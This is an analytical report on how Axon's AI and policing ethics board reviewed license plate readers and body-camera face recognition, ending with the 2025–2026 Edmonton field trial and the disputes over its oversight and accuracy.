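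The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) examined the plan in its second report, published that October. It found good evidence that plate readers help officers find stolen cars, including an improvement of 140% in one study. But most alerts concerned minor matters. The ACLU had examined more than 29 million plate readings from Maryland in the first half of 2012 and found that only 0.2% produced an alert. Of those alerts, 97% were for registration or emissions violations, so only about six in every 100,000 readings pointed to anything else. The other readings still recorded where people had been, and some agencies kept such data for long periods.

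The board made 15 recommendations. It said Axon should let agencies remove minor offences from the alert list and switch off immigration alerts. Axon should also make the shortest workable storage period the default and build in records of who had searched the data. Officers should check a plate themselves before stopping a car, because police had held innocent people at gunpoint after false alerts. The board also said vendors should never profit from fines. One vendor had reportedly given agencies free readers and collected a 25% fee on top of what drivers owed.

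These recommendations also went further on downstream use than the first report had, covering default settings, data sharing and how vendors make money. Two signatories of the 2018 letter responded warmly. EFF called the report "damning" and agreed that plate readers threatened privacy and civil liberties. EPIC's *Axon Ethics Board* (2019) noted that EPIC had made a similar argument to the Supreme Court against stopping cars based on an alert alone.

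The board was advising on a product that Axon had decided to make. Axon announced its plan on the same Wednesday that the board released its criticism. Security Today's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition Technology, and Self-Regulation, To Police Dash Cameras* (2019) called this an unusual step for a major security company. The board did not endorse Axon's entry into the market and postponed judgement until it knew more about the product and its competitors. It expected cheap plate readers to spread whether or not Axon sold them, so it saw some value in a large vendor with better controls.

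In 2020 Axon announced the product, a camera system for police cars called Fleet 3. The board updated its advice, and after a series of meetings Axon agreed to adopt "nearly all" of the recommendations, according to the Policing Project. The board also recommended an audit of Flock Safety, Axon's partner on the technology, and the Policing Project began one. Fleet 3 is the clearest case of Axon changing a product on the board's advice after the coalition had asked for a wider review. The Policing Project's account needs some caution, because it staffed the board and was reporting on its own work. The phrase "nearly all" also doesn't show whether the advice Axon refused was minor.

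The web-page and social-media feature on which Axon reversed course that year was part of Axon Citizen, one of the two products the coalition had named. Board members had worried about privacy, faked videos, over-policing and the safety of people who submitted evidence of police misconduct. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* describes the feature as "discontinued", while the Project's news item reports only that Axon disconnected it from Axon Citizen. In both accounts, the feature no longer gave the public a direct channel to the police through Axon Citizen. The board had moved somewhat closer to the coalition's fourth demand, but it still chose a few products to examine and never committed to reviewing them all.

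## Whether face recognition on body cameras should be ruled out for good

The coalition wanted live face recognition on body cameras ruled out permanently. In June 2019 the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board opposed it only for the time being, writing that the technology was "not currently reliable enough" to justify its use there. The board would consider whether that use could ever be ethical once the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Either position would have kept the product off the market in 2019. The difference began to matter in December 2025, when Axon decided that the software had improved enough to try on officers' cameras in Edmonton, Canada.

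The board warned that even accurate and fair software would make it "far easier for government entities to surveil citizens" and learn which doctors they visit or which meetings they attend. It shared some of the coalition's fear, but where the coalition had written that no safeguard could contain the danger, the board thought narrow design and public rules might. The board also saw a possible benefit that the coalition's letter didn't discuss. People remember faces badly and often identify the wrong person, so software might eventually make fewer mistakes than they do.

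### Three uses that looked harmless

The board evaluated face recognition using the four-step method it recommended to Axon's staff, which involves estimating benefits and harms before considering design. A new design can change those estimates, so members may have to redo them.

To assess the product's benefits, members ask what problem it would solve, how large that problem is, how certain it is that the technology would help, and how people might evade it. A "law enforcement need" isn't enough unless someone names the public safety goal behind it. The questions about harm include whether police would gradually extend the product to new purposes and how the rest of the industry would respond to Axon's example. The board did not expect the method to produce an answer mechanically, and it accepted that reasonable people could weigh the same facts differently.

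The board applied the method to three uses of face recognition that it considered relatively uncontroversial. One was a traffic stop where the driver has forgotten her licence. The board saw great potential benefit in using face recognition to spare her a trip to the station to prove who she is, but members didn't know how often this happens. Those from policing learned informally that it might be fairly common, which was too vague to weigh against the harms. The board also considered requiring the driver's consent, but people often feel unable to refuse an officer. It cited a study of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina, which found that Black men were twice as likely as white men to be searched by consent.

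The board found the search for missing people the most compelling of the three. Families would choose to add a relative, such as a parent with dementia or an abducted child, to a list, and officers' cameras would scan for that person. But if the software failed to recognise an abducted child, an officer might wrongly rule that child out. Members also questioned whether the police or another organisation should run the list.

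The remaining case was a short "most wanted" list chosen by local police. The board saw many benefits in finding the most serious violent offenders, but worried about extending the search to everyone with an open warrant. Most open warrants are for minor offences. In early 2019 New Jersey's Supreme Court dismissed nearly 790,000 of them, for things like speeding and parking violations. The burden would also be unequal. In Ferguson, 92% of the municipal court arrest warrants issued in 2013 were in cases against African Americans.

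The board neither approved nor rejected any of these uses, and wrote that every one was "more complicated than it seemed". This supports the coalition's position, because the board had deliberately picked easy cases and had not tried to assess a camera that scans a crowd.

### The board's conditions

The board set conditions for reconsidering. The software had to become much more reliable on a moving camera, in poor light and at a distance. The board explained that a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy means nothing unless the vendor also states the test conditions. The software also had to work equally well for people of different races, genders and ages. The board called the existing disparities a "complete non-starter", since policing already treats people unequally.

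These aims are clear, but the board set no clear thresholds for meeting them. It gave no maximum error rate and did not say how large a gap between groups would be acceptable. Axon could later announce that the technology had improved, and nobody would have a figure to check the claim against.

The board also would not endorse software that a police force could customise completely, because a force that bought it to find missing children could soon be using it to look for people with unpaid fines. It wanted Axon to sell a product with a fixed set of uses. It leaned towards a camera that would check a face once without recording or keeping the image, and it wanted safeguards against anyone switching the camera to a less accurate algorithm.

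Because of limited battery life, cameras in 2019 could not scan faces throughout a shift, so an officer would probably have to start each scan. As another control, the camera could then require the officer to state a reason aloud or ask a supervisor for approval. This safeguard depended partly on the hardware's limits, and the board acknowledged that the technology would change.

Axon would also have to show evidence that the product solved a real problem and of how large that problem was. Until then, the board saw no need to discuss costs or adoption.

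Finally, the board thought no community should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. It did not insist on a public vote, but it wanted institutions other than the police to take part and people to have a real opportunity to object. For example, people disagree about which database to search. Some prefer only booking photographs because that limits the number of faces. Others prefer driving licence photographs because past arrests were unequal and a wider database spreads the burden more evenly. The board thought reasonable people could disagree about this, and that police officials should not decide it alone. It also did not think judicial warrants could solve everything, since a warrant is a poor way to control mass surveillance.

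### How much accuracy can settle

A hypothetical example shows why the board put reliability first. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 faces per shift and one person in 10,000 is on the watch list. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Over 100 shifts, it would produce about nine correct alerts and 100 false ones. About 11 in 12 alerts would be wrong, despite the low error rate per face, because almost all the people scanned aren't on the list.

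Now suppose engineers cut false positives a hundredfold and the software still detects 90% of the people on the list. The same 100 shifts would then produce about nine correct alerts and one false one. Better software could largely answer the objection about wrong matches. A stricter threshold alone might not, because the software would also miss more people on the list.

An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. If the software wrongly flags 0.02% of one group and 0.18% of another group of the same size, its overall rate is 0.1%, but nine out of ten people it wrongly flags belong to the second group. The board therefore needed separate conditions for overall accuracy and for equal accuracy across groups.

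Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argues for a permanent ban partly because people may stay away from protests if the police might recognise them. It adds that people may avoid asking the police for help if an officer's camera can identify them. A frightened witness or an undocumented victim of a crime would have an obvious reason to hesitate, though it is hard to know in advance how many people would behave this way.

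The board's answer to such fears relied on restrictions and democratic control. These depend on police forces and governments, and on Axon being willing to sell a limited product.

### What Axon promised, and how far advice binds

Axon responded on the day the report came out. AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes a statement in which Smith said that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns" and that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". Its AI team would continue to evaluate the technology and keep the board informed. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* quotes Smith's comment in the same statement that the research would include ways to "de-bias algorithms as the board recommends".

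This promise was narrower than the board's request that Axon commit to not developing face matching products at all, whether for body cameras or for Evidence.com. Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* reported that Axon had agreed to this request, but Smith's quoted words covered only sales, only body cameras and only the present. Continued research was not a breach, since the board had asked Axon to help make algorithms fairer. EFF, one of the coalition's members, wrote that Axon had joined calls to press "the pause button". It noted that the decision followed strong opposition to government face surveillance, including San Francisco's ban that May on the city's own use of it. Axon could end its pause at any time, without the new law a city would need to undo such a ban.

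The board's advice on another product did little to bind Axon. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot of a Taser that could be attached to drones or robots, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. About a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop armed drones for schools and other public places, a use the board had never evaluated. Nine members resigned on 6 June. The statement by Friedman and colleagues has nine signatures, although a later news report implied that only eight had left. Axon halted the plan as they resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, but was promoting armed drones again by the time the former members published their reasons for opposing the pilot. In their statement, the nine still counted the absence of face recognition from Axon's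 products among their successes, but they were no longer on the board to judge whether the conditions of 2019 had been met.

### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the Edmonton police announced that about 50 officers would test face recognition on their cameras until the end of the month, only in daylight. The software compared faces with two watch lists. According to Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, one list had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged in categories such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" and "escape risk". The other added 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

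Officers did not learn of any matches during the trial, and trained staff reviewed the results later. The police said the search would run only when an officer had begun an investigation or was responding to a call, not while officers walked through a crowd. They hoped the software could in future warn officers of a dangerous person nearby so that they could call for help.

Hiding the matches was a serious safeguard because a false alert could not lead an officer to draw a gun on the wrong person. The police could still learn how often the software made mistakes, but they would need more than the list of matches. To count the people the software missed, someone would have to find out independently who had passed in front of the cameras.

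The safeguard did much less to limit surveillance. The cameras still compared the faces of people who had not agreed to take part, and the trial was meant to test whether officers could one day receive the alerts. EFF called the trial an "alarming development" and warned that the technology could let officers instantly identify anyone who crossed their path.

#### Smith's defence

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the Edmonton trial as early research into how face recognition performs in the field, "not a launch". He wrote that Axon had continued laboratory work since 2019 and that the technology had become "significantly more accurate". He chose Edmonton because its police already had experience with face recognition, and said lessons from outside the United States could inform later US tests.

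Several of his commitments follow the board's advice. Axon would set the software to make very few false matches, even if it missed some people on the list. It would immediately discard any face that did not meaningfully resemble someone on the list, and a person would review every possible match. The standards would get stricter as the system came closer to live use. But the board preferred a camera that keeps no images, and the cameras in the trial recorded video while they searched for faces. Deleting the result of a comparison doesn't delete that video.

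Smith's evidence of benefit is weaker. He cited police leaders who call the technology a "game-changer" and a poll in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people. This shows that people expect benefits, but not how often a body camera would find someone the police would otherwise have missed. Live face recognition on the streets of London offers somewhat better evidence, since the Associated Press reports that the police there had used it to make 1,300 arrests in two years. But a count of arrests leaves out mistaken stops and doesn't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

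#### Friedman's criticism

Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea" but that it needed transparency and accountability, and he saw neither. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019. He also thought local legislators should debate the technology before police used it, and that the decision was "certainly not" one for vendors.

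The trial looks premature by the board's conditions. Smith's post gave no error rates, overall or by race and sex. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people, and that disparity was one of the board's main reasons for opposing face recognition. A field test could help measure the gap, but outsiders could judge whether Axon had closed it only if the company published the results.

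The watch lists were also much broader than the short list of most-wanted people the board had imagined. About nine in ten people were on them because of a police flag or caution, not a serious warrant. Smith's post leaves each police force to draw up its own list, the kind of freedom that worried the board.

The length of the list also affects what share of alerts are right. Edmonton has a little over a million residents, so if everyone listed lives there, the two lists cover nearly seven people in every 1,000, about 70 times the share in the illustrative example. With the same 0.1% rate of false positives, about six alerts in seven would be right. But this improvement would come from watching more people rather than from better software. Each added face also gives the software another chance to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list, so the rate of false positives would probably rise.

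The democratic process was also incomplete. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection. But Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the public announcement. McLeod said the police needed her approval before starting, and the police replied that the law required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for her approval. Even if the police were right about the law, Axon's ethics board had asked for public debate before adoption. The announcement came the day before officers began using the cameras, which left no time for that debate.

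### What came out in 2026

Axon had declined to say whose software it was using. In April 2026, documents obtained by the broadcaster CBC News showed that it came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The coalition had asked Axon not to sell or "enable" live face recognition. The word "enable" mattered because Axon could supply the camera and leave the recognition to another company.

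Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their live use of Corsight's model after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution had also given Corsight a mark of trust after an independent assessment. The two assessments are hard to compare without their error rates, and neither concerned the cameras in Edmonton. But they show why the supplier's name should have been public from the start, since outsiders could then have looked for tests of its software.

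A "critical fault" also prevented any matching for a week of the trial, which was planned to last less than a month. This left less evidence for deciding what to do next, and the police asked for three more weeks in January.

Kate Robertson, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but Ben Henderson, the chair of the police commission, disagreed. Robertson said the trial was likely the "most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). As of April 2026, the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project and the police had not yet issued their report on the trial. Henderson said the report should come before any further action.

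Meanwhile, Axon (2026) announced the Body 5 camera on 24 October, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the previous generation. The announcement does not list face recognition among the camera's features. The more expensive Pro version can read a driving licence and search for warrants, but this identifies a person from a document, so it would not help the driver in the board's example, who left her licence at home. Axon says the new hardware can run future AI features directly on the camera, so buyers may not need another camera if the company later decides to offer face recognition. Axon had not yet given a date for general sale.
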